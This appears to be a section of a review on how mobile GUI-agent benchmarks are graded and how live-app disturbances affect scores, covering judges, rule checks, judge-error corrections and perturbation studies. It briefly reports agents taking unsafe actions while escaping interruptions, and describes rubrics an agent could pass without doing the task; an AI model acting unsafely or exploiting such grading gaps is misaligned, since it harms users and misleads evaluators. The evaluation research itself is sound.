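After a run on a live app, the tester has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked, usually without access to the app's data. In the sandboxed MobileWorld, as D'Oro and colleagues describe it, checks of the app's state query the chat app's database, read files on the phone or receive a signal from the app. These checks work because the testers host the servers and have full access to the emulators' files. With a commercial app, the company holds the database, the phone's security keeps other programs from reading the app's files, and the app sends testers no signal. Testers can still read a few outcomes directly, such as a system setting, but for most tasks they need another way to grade the run.

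State checks are sometimes wrong too. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of the checking scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. The scripts had passed no failed runs, but they had rejected 34 runs that two annotators agreed were successful. In one of these, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

### Human graders

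Tencent's annotators grade HyMobileWorld runs blind, looking at both the agent's actions and its final answer. Blinding normally hides which model produced a run, so graders can't favour their employer's model. Reviewing is slow because testing seven models on 150 tasks produces 1,050 runs.

Blinding also doesn't settle what counts as success. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labeled 931 phone runs, with two to four students on each. Pairs of students gave the same label 88.4% of the time on average, and the students discussed the runs they disagreed on until they agreed. Some disagreements are about how much evidence is enough. In an example from *EVIDENT* (2026), a person and one model judge accepted an answer that the agent had read in search results, while two other model judges required the agent to open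 the city's own alerts page.

### Rules over the screen's structure and text

Xiaomi grades RealMobile with rules that experts write for each task. The rules use each screen's structured list of elements. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, the software first reads the text in each screenshot, because the element list misses some words, such as those inside images. It then checks the task's veto conditions, then its sub-goals.

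For a task that includes finding a train from Beijing to Shanghai, one rule looks for a page in the travel app Ctrip with Beijing as the departure station, Shanghai as the arrival station and the word "Tomorrow". Another rule checks that the agent added something to a cart by looking for a tap inside an "add to cart" button. Short programs check the order of events and whether the agent carried facts correctly from one app to another.

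Rules miss any requirement that their writers left out. In another task, the user wants the agent to find a rainy-day playlist on RedNote and add three of its songs to "Favorites" in QQ Music. The four sub-goals are to find the playlist, open QQ Music, search for three songs there, and search for the right three. An agent could therefore get full marks without adding any songs to "Favorites". Similarly, the tap rule for the cart would accept a tap that the phone didn't register.

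Xiaomi's developers refined these rules until they agreed closely with experts, but the report doesn't give a figure for the agreement. *MobileBench-OL*, which uses similar rules, does. People checked all 1,080 runs by UI-TARS-1.5 and found that the rules had passed 534 of the 556 successful runs and 5 of the 524 failed ones, an agreement of 97.5%. This is a strong result, but the test favoured the rules because the team had developed them using the same agent's runs. Another agent might take a valid route that the rules don't cover.

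### Graphs of accepted paths

*MobiFlow* (2026) replaces the app with a graph of recorded screens. People do each task several times on the real app while a tool records every screen and action. Software then merges screens that lead to the same next steps, so an agent can start along one recorded route and finish along another. Posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes about 15 steps, and seven recordings were enough to cover the valid routes. Building the graph for this task took less than ten minutes.

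The graph stays small because it leaves out everything unrelated to the task. Popular apps average 55.8 interactive elements per screen, but only about 1.7 matter for a given task. Over five steps, following every element would produce about 540 million routes (55.8⁵), compared with about 14 (1.7⁵) when following only the relevant ones.

During the test, a correct action brings up the next recorded screen, and the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal. A wrong action leaves the screen unchanged or brings up a blank page or a prompt. Every agent therefore gets the same test, and nobody has to interpret the result. But this is a replay of a commercial app, and it can be easier than the live app, where a wrong tap might open another page or send a message.

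Grading against recordings can also be harsher. *MobiAgent* (2025), which describes an earlier version of MobiFlow, warns that it can fail an agent that finds a new successful route. The later MobiFlow paper found that general models took more varied routes than specialist ones, so routes missing from the graph would probably lower general models' scores more.

### Key words followed by a model

SPA-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, combines a text rule with a model judge. Annotators list words that the final screen must contain, such as "notification" and "history" for the task of turning on notification history. Software searches the screenshots for these words, from last to first. If no screenshot contains them all, the run fails immediately. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges the run from its screenshots and actions. The first stage saves money, but if an app update renames the page, every agent will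 fail the task before GPT-4o judges its run.

Tasks that cross apps need more preparation. A model divides the task into one subtask per app, and a person reviews the division. Another model then divides the run in the same way, and the software grades the parts in order, stopping at the first failure. It also passes facts from earlier parts to later ones. If the agent has to find a job on LinkedIn and write the company's name in a note, the judge of the second part needs the name of the company the agent found. A run that can't be divided in the expected order fails, which could penalise an agent that sensibly goes back to check something.

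Chen and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people as an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of successful runs that the judge passes. The score is 0.926 for English single-app tasks, 0.884 for Chinese ones and 0.845 for cross-app tasks. MobileBench-OL's rules have an F1 score of 0.975.

### Model judges

A model judge needs no rules for individual tasks, so testers can use it on any app. Its accuracy depends on the model and on what it is given. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with five models on their 931 runs, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge used their simplest method, in which Gemini 3 Flash received the actions and up to 48 reduced screenshots from across the run. With only the final screenshot, the same model was 85.5% accurate.

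The final screen is often poor evidence of whether a run succeeded. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop benchmark, found that its judge sometimes rejected a run because the agent had reached the right state but then hidden it by switching windows. The judge also sometimes passed a run because the actions looked successful, even though another window covered the actual result. The same problem arises when a phone agent changes a setting and then returns to the home screen.

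Judge models also differ in how strictly they grade. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing grading methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes marked as failures, often because the judge relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures marked as successes. That judge tended to overlook a condition, such as the *nearest* car park, or to accept a half-finished task.

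Combining judges doesn't remove this problem, because they make many of the same mistakes. At least four of the five GPT-5-mini methods were wrong together on 48 of the 931 runs. If they had erred independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about three. The pass rate also depends on how many votes a run needs. Using all six methods with GPT-5-mini, a threshold of three votes passes about 55% of the runs, close to the 53% that people passed. A threshold of five passes only about 37%, so the benchmark would seem much harder even with the same agents and tasks.

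The format of the record also affects how lenient a judge is. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that assessed each run as a whole was too lenient on 79 grading criteria and too strict on 69, so its errors nearly cancelled out. A judge that worked step by step was too lenient on 188, and its average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people. In *EVIDENT*, judges agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when they saw raw screenshots and 89% to 97% when an earlier step had extracted the relevant evidence. The raw-screenshot figures are far below those of Wang and colleagues, probably because *EVIDENT* also grades whether what the agent saw supports its answer. Most of the disagreements in *EVIDENT* were about that support rather than whether the agent had completed the task.

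### AutoJudge

AutoJudge, the MAI-UI Team's panel of five model judges for MobileWorld-Real, has to decide whether the agent or the environment caused a failure, which none of those tests required a judge to do. The judges work independently, and each gives a short reason with its verdict. The majority decides, but five votes on three possible verdicts can split two, two and one, so the procedure needs a rule for ties.

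The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* compares AutoJudge with human annotators on 666 runs on which the annotators had reached a clear verdict. The two agreed on 618, or 92.8%. The table gives the counts.

| AutoJudge's verdict | Annotators: pass | Annotators: agent failure | Annotators: environment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 455 | 17 | 1 |
| Failed | 15 | 144 | 9 |
| Environment error | 1 | 5 | 19 |

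The columns show how well AutoJudge recognises each outcome. It recognised 455 of 471 successes (96.6%), 144 of 166 agent failures (86.7%) and 19 of 29 environment errors (65.5%). The report's own figures for these classes are 96.2%, 85.7% and 76.0%, but they are calculated along the rows, so they show how often AutoJudge's verdicts matched the annotators' labels. Of the runs AutoJudge called environment errors, 76.0% were environment errors according to the annotators.

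Experts then reviewed the disagreements and sided with AutoJudge more often than with the annotators. The team concludes that AutoJudge's true accuracy is above 92.8%. That may be right, but the experts didn't review runs on which AutoJudge and the annotators agreed, so they couldn't find mistakes that both had made. For example, both might pass a run in which a message appeared on the screen but never reached the server.

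### Counting environment errors

The MAI-UI Team leaves environment errors out of the success rate. An agent with 330 passes, 49 failures and 30 environment errors therefore scores 87.1% (330/379). Counting the errors as failures would lower its score to 80.7% (330/409).

Runs in which the service is down could be excluded because no agent can finish a task under those conditions. Counting them would measure the tester's phones and network, and a laboratory with better-maintained accounts would report higher success rates for the same agent. On the other hand, the user still doesn't get the coffee or the train ticket, so a success rate that includes these runs better estimates how often the whole service works, provided that the tester's phones resemble the user's.

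Excluding runs that end in environment errors can also distort comparisons between agents. If a task's checkout page is broken that day, a strong agent might reach it and get an environment error, which removes the run from its score, while a weak agent might get lost on the search page and get a failure. The task was impossible for both agents, but only the weak agent's score drops. Testers could avoid this by running the agents at about the same time and dropping the task for all of them if the environment made it impossible for one.

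Some failures are hard to attribute to either the environment or the agent. A CAPTCHA can be an environment error, but MobileWorld-Real lets agents ask the user to solve one, so an agent that never asks has arguably made a mistake. The agent might also have triggered the CAPTCHA by tapping the same button repeatedly.

If a judge labels such mistakes as environment errors, the success rate rises. If 10 of the 30 environment errors in the example were really the agent's fault, the correct rate would be 330/389, or 84.8%, instead of 87.1%. In the 666 checked runs, AutoJudge made the opposite mistake more often. It labeled 9 environment errors as agent failures and 5 agent failures as environment errors.

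The annotators attributed only 29 of the 666 runs, or 4.4%, to the environment. If that share is typical of MobileWorld-Real, counting environment errors as failures would lower a score of 86% by about four points. That is a small part of the 28-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on MobileWorld-Real and its lower score on MobileWorld.

### Correcting for judge error

A judge's mistakes also change how hard a benchmark looks, and the size of the change depends on how good the agent is. Let p be the agent's true success rate. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of successful runs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of failed runs that it fails. The observed rate combines the successes that the judge recognises with the failures that it wrongly passes:

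observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have also graded.

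For AutoJudge, leaving out every run that either side called an environment error gives a sensitivity of 455/470, or 0.968, and a specificity of 144/161, or 0.894. The best agent on MobileWorld-Real has an observed rate of 92.2%, which becomes

(0.922 + 0.894 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.894 − 1) = 0.816 / 0.862 = 94.7%

UI-Venus-1.5-30B has an observed rate of 33.0%, which becomes

(0.330 + 0.894 − 1) / 0.862 = 0.224 / 0.862 = 26.0%

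The high score falls because a strong agent has many successes for the judge to miss, and the low score rises because a weak agent has many failures for the judge to wrongly pass. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of about 77%. Judge error therefore makes the benchmark look easier than it is for weak agents and slightly harder for strong ones, which here narrows the gap between them from 69 points to 59.

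The next table shows the success rates that three graders would report for agents with different true success rates. The figures for AndroidWorld's state check are based on how well it agreed with the human labels from Wang and colleagues.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed if true rate is 20% | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's state check | 0.872 | 0.992 | 18.1% | 44.0% | 78.5% |
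| MobileBench-OL's rules | 0.960 | 0.990 | 20.0% | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| AutoJudge | 0.968 | 0.894 | 27.8% | 53.7% | 88.2% |

An agent that actually completes half of the tasks on each of two benchmarks could thus score almost ten points higher on the one that uses AutoJudge. In the earlier comparison, nine of ten models scored higher on MobileWorld-Real than on MobileWorld. Correcting the live scores doesn't reverse any of those nine results, but it shrinks the gap between Kimi K2.6's two scores from 7.0 points to 4.7 and slightly widens Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Kimi K2.6's gap could disappear if MobileWorld's state checks also reject some successful runs.

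*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With AutoJudge's denominator of 0.862, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate. With a denominator of 0.2, it would become five points. The correction can also give impossible results. With AutoJudge's figures, it turns the best agent's 97.5% on AndroidDaily into a true success rate of 100.8%.

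Using one set of figures for every agent also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. That's doubtful, because it is easier to spot a failure when an agent stops on the wrong page than when it books the right hotel for the wrong night. If AutoJudge's specificity were 0.97 for UI-Venus-1.5-30B, the agent's corrected score would be 32.0%, not 26.0%. State checks have the same problem. The best system from Favreau and colleagues scored 98.0% under AndroidWorld's official checker, which would be practically impossible if the checker rejected 13% of that system's successes. Some of the runs the checker rejected may also have been real failures that people couldn't see in the screenshots.

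A safer method is to have people grade a random sample of each agent's own runs. The simplest estimate is the human success rate on the sample, plus the judge's rate on the remaining runs, minus the judge's rate on the sample. If people pass 30% of the sample while the judge passes 36% of it and 33% of the other runs, the estimate is 30 + 33 − 36, or 27%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined version that weights the judge's part to reduce random error. Both versions take more human work because every new agent needs its own sample.

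### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Even with a perfect judge, the score depends on how much credit an unfinished task gets. For RealMobile, the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* gives both the success rate and *progress*, the average share of sub-goals that a model reached.

| Model | Success (%) | Progress (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 89.6 | 4.6 |
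| Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.0 | 88.1 | 8.1 |
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 (30B) | 72.0 | 85.8 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0 | 74.8 | 14.8 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 33.0 | 50.8 | 17.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking | 31.0 | 51.7 | 20.7 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 21.0 | 44.6 | 23.6 |

Partial credit raises low scores most, so Gemini leads UI-Venus by 64 points on success but by only 45 on progress. Partial credit can also change the ranking. MAI-UI-8B is ahead of GUI-Owl on success but behind it on progress.

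Much of the gap between progress and completion follows from arithmetic. Suppose a task has four sub-goals in sequence, and an agent has a 70% chance of reaching each one if it has reached those before it. It completes 0.7⁴, or 24%, of such tasks, but its average progress is (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴)/4, or 44%. UI-Venus's scores are close to these, so its higher progress score doesn't necessarily mean that it has particular difficulty with finishing.

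Subtracting the completed tasks shows how far each model got on the rest. UI-Venus reached (44.6 − 21.0)/(100 − 21.0), or 30%, of the sub-goals in the tasks it didn't complete. Gemini reached 31%, but it had far fewer unfinished tasks, and they were probably harder. Both figures include any runs that a veto reduced to zero.

Partial credit is useful for diagnosis, especially on long tasks, because all-or-nothing scoring alone hides how much of a task the agent could do. In *MobileBench-OL*, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.0% of the basic tasks and met 64.8% of their conditions. On tasks of at least 20 steps, it completed only 15.0% of the tasks but met 45.3% of the conditions.

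But the amount of credit depends on how the test's designers divide the task. In the playlist task, opening QQ Music earns as much as finding the playlist. If the designers split an easy first step into two, every weak agent's progress score would rise even though the phone and the task stayed the same. Partial progress may also be worth little to the user, for example if the agent finds a train ticket but doesn't buy it.

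A comparison between benchmarks has to use the same kind of score for both. Most AndroidWorld tasks are graded all-or-nothing. UI-Venus-1.5-30B scores 56.6 points lower on RealMobile than on AndroidWorld when RealMobile is graded by success, but only 33.0 points lower when it is graded by progress. The smaller drop makes the live benchmark look easier only because the progress score gives credit for unfinished tasks.

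## Experiments that keep the task and change the environment

Sandboxed and live benchmarks differ in their tasks, apps and graders as well as their environments. Researchers can isolate the effect of the environment by running the same agent on the same task with and without a single perturbation, a disturbance added on purpose. If an added pop-up is the only difference, a consistent drop in success must come from the pop-up.

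### The paired difference

For task i, let yᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds under ordinary conditions and 0 if it fails, and let zᵢ be its result on the same task with the perturbation. Over n tasks, the paired difference is

D = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − yᵢ) = (G − L)/n

where L counts the tasks that the agent completes only under ordinary conditions, and G counts those it completes only with the perturbation. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks normally and 45 when pop-ups appear. If it lost 20 tasks and gained 5, D is (5 − 20)/100, or −15 percentage points.

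The five gains probably come from luck, since pop-ups rarely make a task easier and the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Luck will have caused some of the 20 losses too. Testers can measure this effect by running the agent twice under ordinary conditions and counting the tasks whose result changes.

In a paired experiment, task difficulty and the agent's unfamiliarity with an app are the same in both runs, so their effects largely cancel out, which they don't when researchers compare two benchmarks. But D describes only one change, one agent and one set of tasks. It also depends on the starting point, because an agent that normally completes 10% of the tasks can't lose more than 10 percentage points.

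### AndroidReality

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues applied this design to AndroidWorld. Their benchmark, AndroidReality, keeps AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, emulator and state checks. A layer of software between the agent and the phone adds one of 24 perturbations, which fall into three groups. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What changes | Examples | Tasks |
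|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Dark theme, larger or smaller text, denser display, landscape orientation, half-loaded pages | 44 |
| What happens between steps | Advertisements, consent requests, security warnings, notifications, update prompts | 44 |
| What the agent's actions do | Dropped or delayed actions, frozen screens, an app that needs restarting | 28 |

Some of the settings are mild. Large text is 35% bigger than normal, random dropping discards 8% of actions, and random lag delays 15% of actions by 1.5 seconds. Each task has one fixed perturbation, the same for every agent. The agents get 20 times as many steps as a person needs, so closing an advertisement shouldn't by itself use up the limit.

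Six agents ran the whole set both ways, once each.

| Agent | Ordinary (%) | Perturbed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8 | 48.3 | −15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 41.8 | −22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7 | 26.3 | −22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1 | 29.7 | −13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9 | 37.1 | −19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7 | 43.1 | −24.6 |

Larger models weren't sturdier. GUI-Owl-32B did slightly better than the 7B version under ordinary conditions and more than six points worse with perturbations.

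Liu and colleagues conclude that changing what the agent sees does the most harm and changing its actions does the least. Results for two of the agents show how much this varies.

| Agent | What the agent sees | What happens between steps | What its actions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 54.5 → 29.5 (−25.0) | 31.8 → 29.5 (−2.3) | 42.9 → 30.4 (−12.5) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.8 → 43.2 (−13.6) | 61.4 → 35.2 (−26.1) | 50.0 → 30.4 (−19.6) |

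The order in the conclusion is wrong for the 8B agent, because changes to what it sees lowered its score the least and interruptions lowered it the most. Interruptions also lowered GUI-Owl-1.5-2B's score by 29.5 points and GUI-Owl-32B's by 26.1. Liu and colleagues point out that the 4B agent lost very little partly because its starting score was low. Each task has only one perturbation, so the three columns compare different tasks. The experiment is therefore properly paired within each column, but not for deciding which kind of perturbation is worst.

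The effects of single perturbations are larger but less certain. With a message notification, the six agents' average success fell from 73.3% to 13.3%. A denser display reduced it from 59.4% to 12.5%, and a frozen screen from 69.4% to 47.2%. Judging from the percentages, these averages cover only five, eight and six tasks respectively. Liu and colleagues also singled out these three perturbations because all six agents did worse under them, and selecting results this way tends to favour perturbations with unlucky runs. Switching to the dark theme raised the 8B agent's score, probably by good luck.

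In one pair of runs, GUI-Owl-32B completed a task to record and save an audio clip under normal conditions but failed when a security warning appeared. It tapped through to the security settings, got stuck there and never returned to the recording.

The recovery checks reduced GUI-Owl-7B's failures from 44 to 35 on ordinary AndroidWorld and from 60 to 50 with perturbations. The perturbations therefore added 16 failures without the checks and 15 with them. The checks improved the agent's general performance on the tasks but hardly reduced the harm from the perturbations. Without the results on ordinary AndroidWorld, the drop from 60 to 50 could be mistaken for improved robustness.

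### Matched clean and noisy apps

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a clean and a noisy version of each test environment in *RealGUINoise*, which covers 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. For the phone tasks, they wrote the disturbances into the apps' source code. This gives close control over when a disturbance appears, but it rules out commercial apps, whose code the researchers don't have. The seven phone disturbances are overlays, promotions, larger text, rotated screens, incoming calls, notifications that drop down over the app, and an on-screen keyboard that gets in the way.

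Two phone agents took the test, both using GPT-5.5, so the difference between them comes from the software around the model.

| Agent | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Runs without unsafe actions, clean (%) | Noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0 | 25.7 | 100 | 80.0 |
| AppAgent | 40.0 | 8.6 | 100 | 54.3 |

The two agents are indistinguishable on clean apps, but Mobile-Agent-E completes three times as many tasks on noisy ones. A sandboxed benchmark without disturbances would have ranked them equal. The last two columns measure something that success rates miss, because an agent that taps the wrong thing to escape an interruption can do harm as well as fail the task.

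These scores aren't directly comparable with AndroidReality's. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and a task counts as completed if any attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, and attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

Counting the best of three attempts hides much of the drop in success rate for reliable agents and exaggerates it for weak ones. If an agent's chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60%, its best-of-three score falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%. If the chance falls from 30% to 10%, the score falls from 65.7% to 27.1%.

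The agents also had only ten steps per attempt. People completed a sample of the noisy tasks within that limit, but an agent that spends three steps on an incoming call has only seven left for the task. Under AndroidReality's generous limit, the agent could handle the same call and still have enough steps to finish.

Wu and colleagues also compared the routes that agents took. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean run into the noisy one, then divided by the length of the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, this ratio averaged 0.81, or about eight edits for a ten-step route. Two clean runs would also differ somewhat, so the disturbances don't account for all of the difference. A changed route is a poor sign of failure. Among the web agents, the one with the most altered routes also had the highest success rate on noisy pages, probably because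 it kept trying other ways to reach the goal.

### Added faults on commercial apps

Unlike AndroidReality and RealGUINoise, *MobileBench-OL* (January 2026) uses live commercial apps, running on physical phones. Its five sets, 1,080 tasks in all, cover basic functions in 12 popular apps (310 tasks), less common apps (340), tasks of at least 20 steps (60), functions that are hard to find (60) and resistance to noise (310). The noise set repeats the 310 basic tasks with faults added to whatever the live apps do on their own, which makes the two sets a paired experiment.

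Each step has a 20% chance of a fault. The software may carry out an action twice, ignore it, show a loading page, or show a pop-up that stays until the agent taps the right close button. The developers prepared five loading pages and five pop-ups for each app. The percentages for each kind of fault imply that each kind occurred in about 77 tasks.

| Agent | Ordinary (%) | With faults (%) | Difference (points) | Repeated action (%) | Ignored action (%) | Loading page (%) | Pop-up (%) |
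|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0 | 56.8 | −4.2 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8 | 41.0 | −5.8 | 43.0 | 37.2 | 46.1 | 37.7 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5 | 37.4 | −9.0 | 49.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 |
| M3A | 40.7 | 16.5 | −24.2 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6 | 31.0 | −0.6 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| T3A | 21.6 | 5.8 | −15.8 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

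Pop-ups caused nearly all of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's drop in score. It completed 41.6% of the tasks with pop-ups and about 60% with each of the other faults, which is close to its ordinary score. Mobile-Agent-V2 shows the same pattern more strongly. M3A did badly with every kind of fault, so an average across agents would not describe any of them well.

Only one button dismisses the pop-ups here. On many real phones, an agent could also dismiss one with the back button or by tapping outside it, or the pop-up might disappear by itself. Some of the measured harm may come from this restriction.

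Two other benchmarks also test interruptions. GUI-Robust has 5,318 tasks and seven kinds of anomaly, but it uses still screenshots, which can show whether an agent finds the close button but not whether it then forgets what it was doing. D-GARA runs 152 tasks in seven apps on an emulator, with five kinds of anomaly. *MobileBench-OL* explains that each interruption in D-GARA is set up by hand for a particular task. The interruption can therefore come at a moment when it matters, whereas random faults often come when they do little harm.

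### Where the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues attribute failures to changed layouts, whereas *MobileBench-OL* attributes them to pop-ups. Wu and colleagues found that, across web and phone tasks, timing problems reduced success the most, by 35.3% relative to its clean level, and visual noise reduced it the least, by 16.0%.

Much of this comes from how the studies classify faults. On phones, Wu and colleagues' timing category consists of incoming calls and drop-down notifications, which AndroidReality would class as interruptions. Those two disturbances reduced the success rate on the affected phone tasks to zero. Message notifications were also among the worst perturbations in AndroidReality. The studies agree fairly well that agents tend to do badly when something unexpected appears over the app, and that many cope with an occasional lost or late action by trying again.

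The two papers report different results for changes in appearance. AndroidReality's denser displays and landscape screens move every button, while the visual noise in Wu and colleagues' RealGUINoise includes grey and washed-out web pages, which leave the buttons in place. AndroidReality also tested small specialist models that may have learned where buttons usually are, whereas most of the agents in RealGUINoise used GPT-5.5. A changed layout could easily be a much bigger problem for the small models than for agents using GPT-5.5.

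Interruptions matter more than theme or text size for the gap between sandboxed and live scores, because a tester can use the same display settings on a live benchmark's phones as in a sandbox but can't stop a shopping app from showing an offer.

The sizes of the drops also conflict. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 4.2 points in MobileBench-OL but about 36 in AndroidReality. The larger figure isn't a paired result, because Liu and colleagues took the agent's ordinary score of 64.2% from its developers' paper. Differences in the model version or set-up may therefore account for much of the gap. The smaller figure is better evidence about this agent, though it covers short tasks averaging fewer than six steps.

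GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost 24.6 points when AndroidReality added a disturbance to every AndroidWorld task. This is much smaller than the drop between AndroidWorld and RealMobile, a live benchmark, where the model's two versions lost 39 and 48 points. The comparison is rough because RealMobile also has different tasks and apps, and because a live run may contain several disturbances, while AndroidReality adds only one kind at a time.

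### Simulated copies of commercial apps

Researchers can build a simulated copy of a commercial app that leaves out what makes the app live, rather than add faults to a sandbox. If the copy is otherwise faithful, the difference between an agent's success rates in the copy and in the original measures the effect of the live environment.

*ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to write the copies. An agent receives a description of an app, with screenshots where available, and drafts a specification of its pages and features. It then writes the app as a web page and reviews its work, a cycle it repeated 15 times in one example. Next it adds tasks and a program to check each one. Another agent tries the tasks, and people examine the failures to see whether the agent or the copy caused them. *ScaleWoB* includes 120 phone tasks in 63 apps, based on a survey asking 86 people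 what they wanted help with. The copies store their data in the browser, and one command resets them.

MobileGym is another browser-based simulator, with copies of 12 commercial apps. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 35 more. They start with each app's data and a map of its pages, then draw the screens. For an "add to cart" button, the map records that the item joins the cart and that the checker should confirm the item and quantity. People then compare each copy with the live app and correct it. The median new app has 86 transitions between pages, and the new apps average nearly twice as many transitions as the original apps.

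Tencent trains agents on PhoneWorld, a set of 34 simulated apps built from 18 reusable components. *HyMobileAgent* reports more than 34,000 single-app tasks and 500 cross-app tasks. Reusing components makes apps easier to add, but an agent may learn the components rather than the variety of real interfaces. *APPSim-Bench* has 557 tasks in 17 copies of Chinese and English apps, including WeChat, Amazon and YouTube. Its developers correct each copy until the parts that the tasks need match the benchmark's specification, so the rest of the copy may be less complete.

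These copies can test actions that live benchmarks leave out. In one of Yan and colleagues' tasks, the agent buys an insulated flask on a simulated Taobao, has it sent to the address labelled "School", and pays in instalments. The checker requires a paid order with the right address and payment method.

Most of the features missing from the copies are ones that make live apps troublesome. PhoneWorld has none of the login, payment and anti-bot restrictions that hinder agents on real phones. ScaleWoB has no tasks that cross apps, and it excludes requests that needed unavailable permissions or connections to other platforms. Its apps also don't provide an accessibility tree, so an agent that relies on one can't be tested on them. In any copy, prices stay the same unless the developers program them to change.

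### Whether results in a copy carry over

Agents can do badly even without live faults such as expired logins or unreliable servers. On the 74 ScaleWoB tasks that don't require a structured answer, MAI-UI-8B completed 31.8% and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 14.9%, while people completed 96.0%. The same two agents scored 70.7% and 71.6% on AndroidWorld, which is 39 and 57 points higher. MAI-UI-8B's ScaleWoB score is close to its 33.0% on the live RealMobile, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks differ.

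Commercial-style controls account for some of the difficulty. Eleven of the ScaleWoB tasks need precise movements, such as dragging a slider or setting a date picker. People completed all 11, Gemini 3 Pro completed five, and the other agents averaged between 0.5 and 1.5.

To check whether the copies predict results on real apps, Liu, Ye and colleagues wrote 20 similar tasks for 17 real apps, such as liking the second post on Lei Jun's RedNote page, and had people grade the runs. The five agents ranked in the same order as on ScaleWoB. This match is stronger evidence because AndroidWorld ranks the agents quite differently. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scores highest of the five on AndroidWorld and lowest on ScaleWoB.

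But agents can rank in the same order on both even if the copies are much too easy. If real apps reduced every agent's score by 20 points, the order would stay the same. The real tasks also only resemble the simulated ones, so the scores can't be compared task by task. The test supports using the copies to choose between agents, but not to predict how often one will succeed on a customer's phone.

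Yan and colleagues tested training gains on real devices, using the hardest level of SPA-Bench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of third-party apps.

| Model | Before training (%) | After learning from demonstrations (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 25.5 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| 27B | 31.9 | 57.4 | 59.6 |

The 27B model nearly doubled its score and came within nine points of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 68.1%. About two thirds of the demonstrations (7,725 of 11,643) came from emulators running real apps, including commercial ones such as Bilibili, Booking.com and eBay. The other third came from simulated apps, and the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed to the improvement.

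The reinforcement learning stage is more informative because it ran only in simulated apps. It added 2.2 points for the 27B model and nothing for the 9B one. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 47 tasks, on which 2.2 points is one task. That is too small a difference to support Yan and colleagues' suggestion that the gain shows improved transfer to real devices. Trace2World gained 11 points on AndroidDaily, also after reinforcement learning in simulated apps, which is stronger evidence that such training can help.

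The variety of apps used in training seems to matter at least as much as realism. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 emulator runs and increased the number of apps from 15 to 53. Success on AndroidWorld apps that the model hadn't trained on rose from 60.7% to 67.5%, while success on familiar ones fell from 73.7% to 71.4%. Simulated apps may be most useful for adding this variety, since developers can create new ones without needing accounts or a pool of phones.

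### What these experiments can miss

A paired difference shows the harm a fault does when it occurs, not how often it occurs. MobileBench-OL's 20% chance per step means that about 70% of runs of average length would meet at least one fault, and AndroidReality has one in every task. If wₖ is the share of live runs with fault k, and δₖ is the drop in success when that fault is present, the expected loss on live apps is

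Σ wₖδₖ

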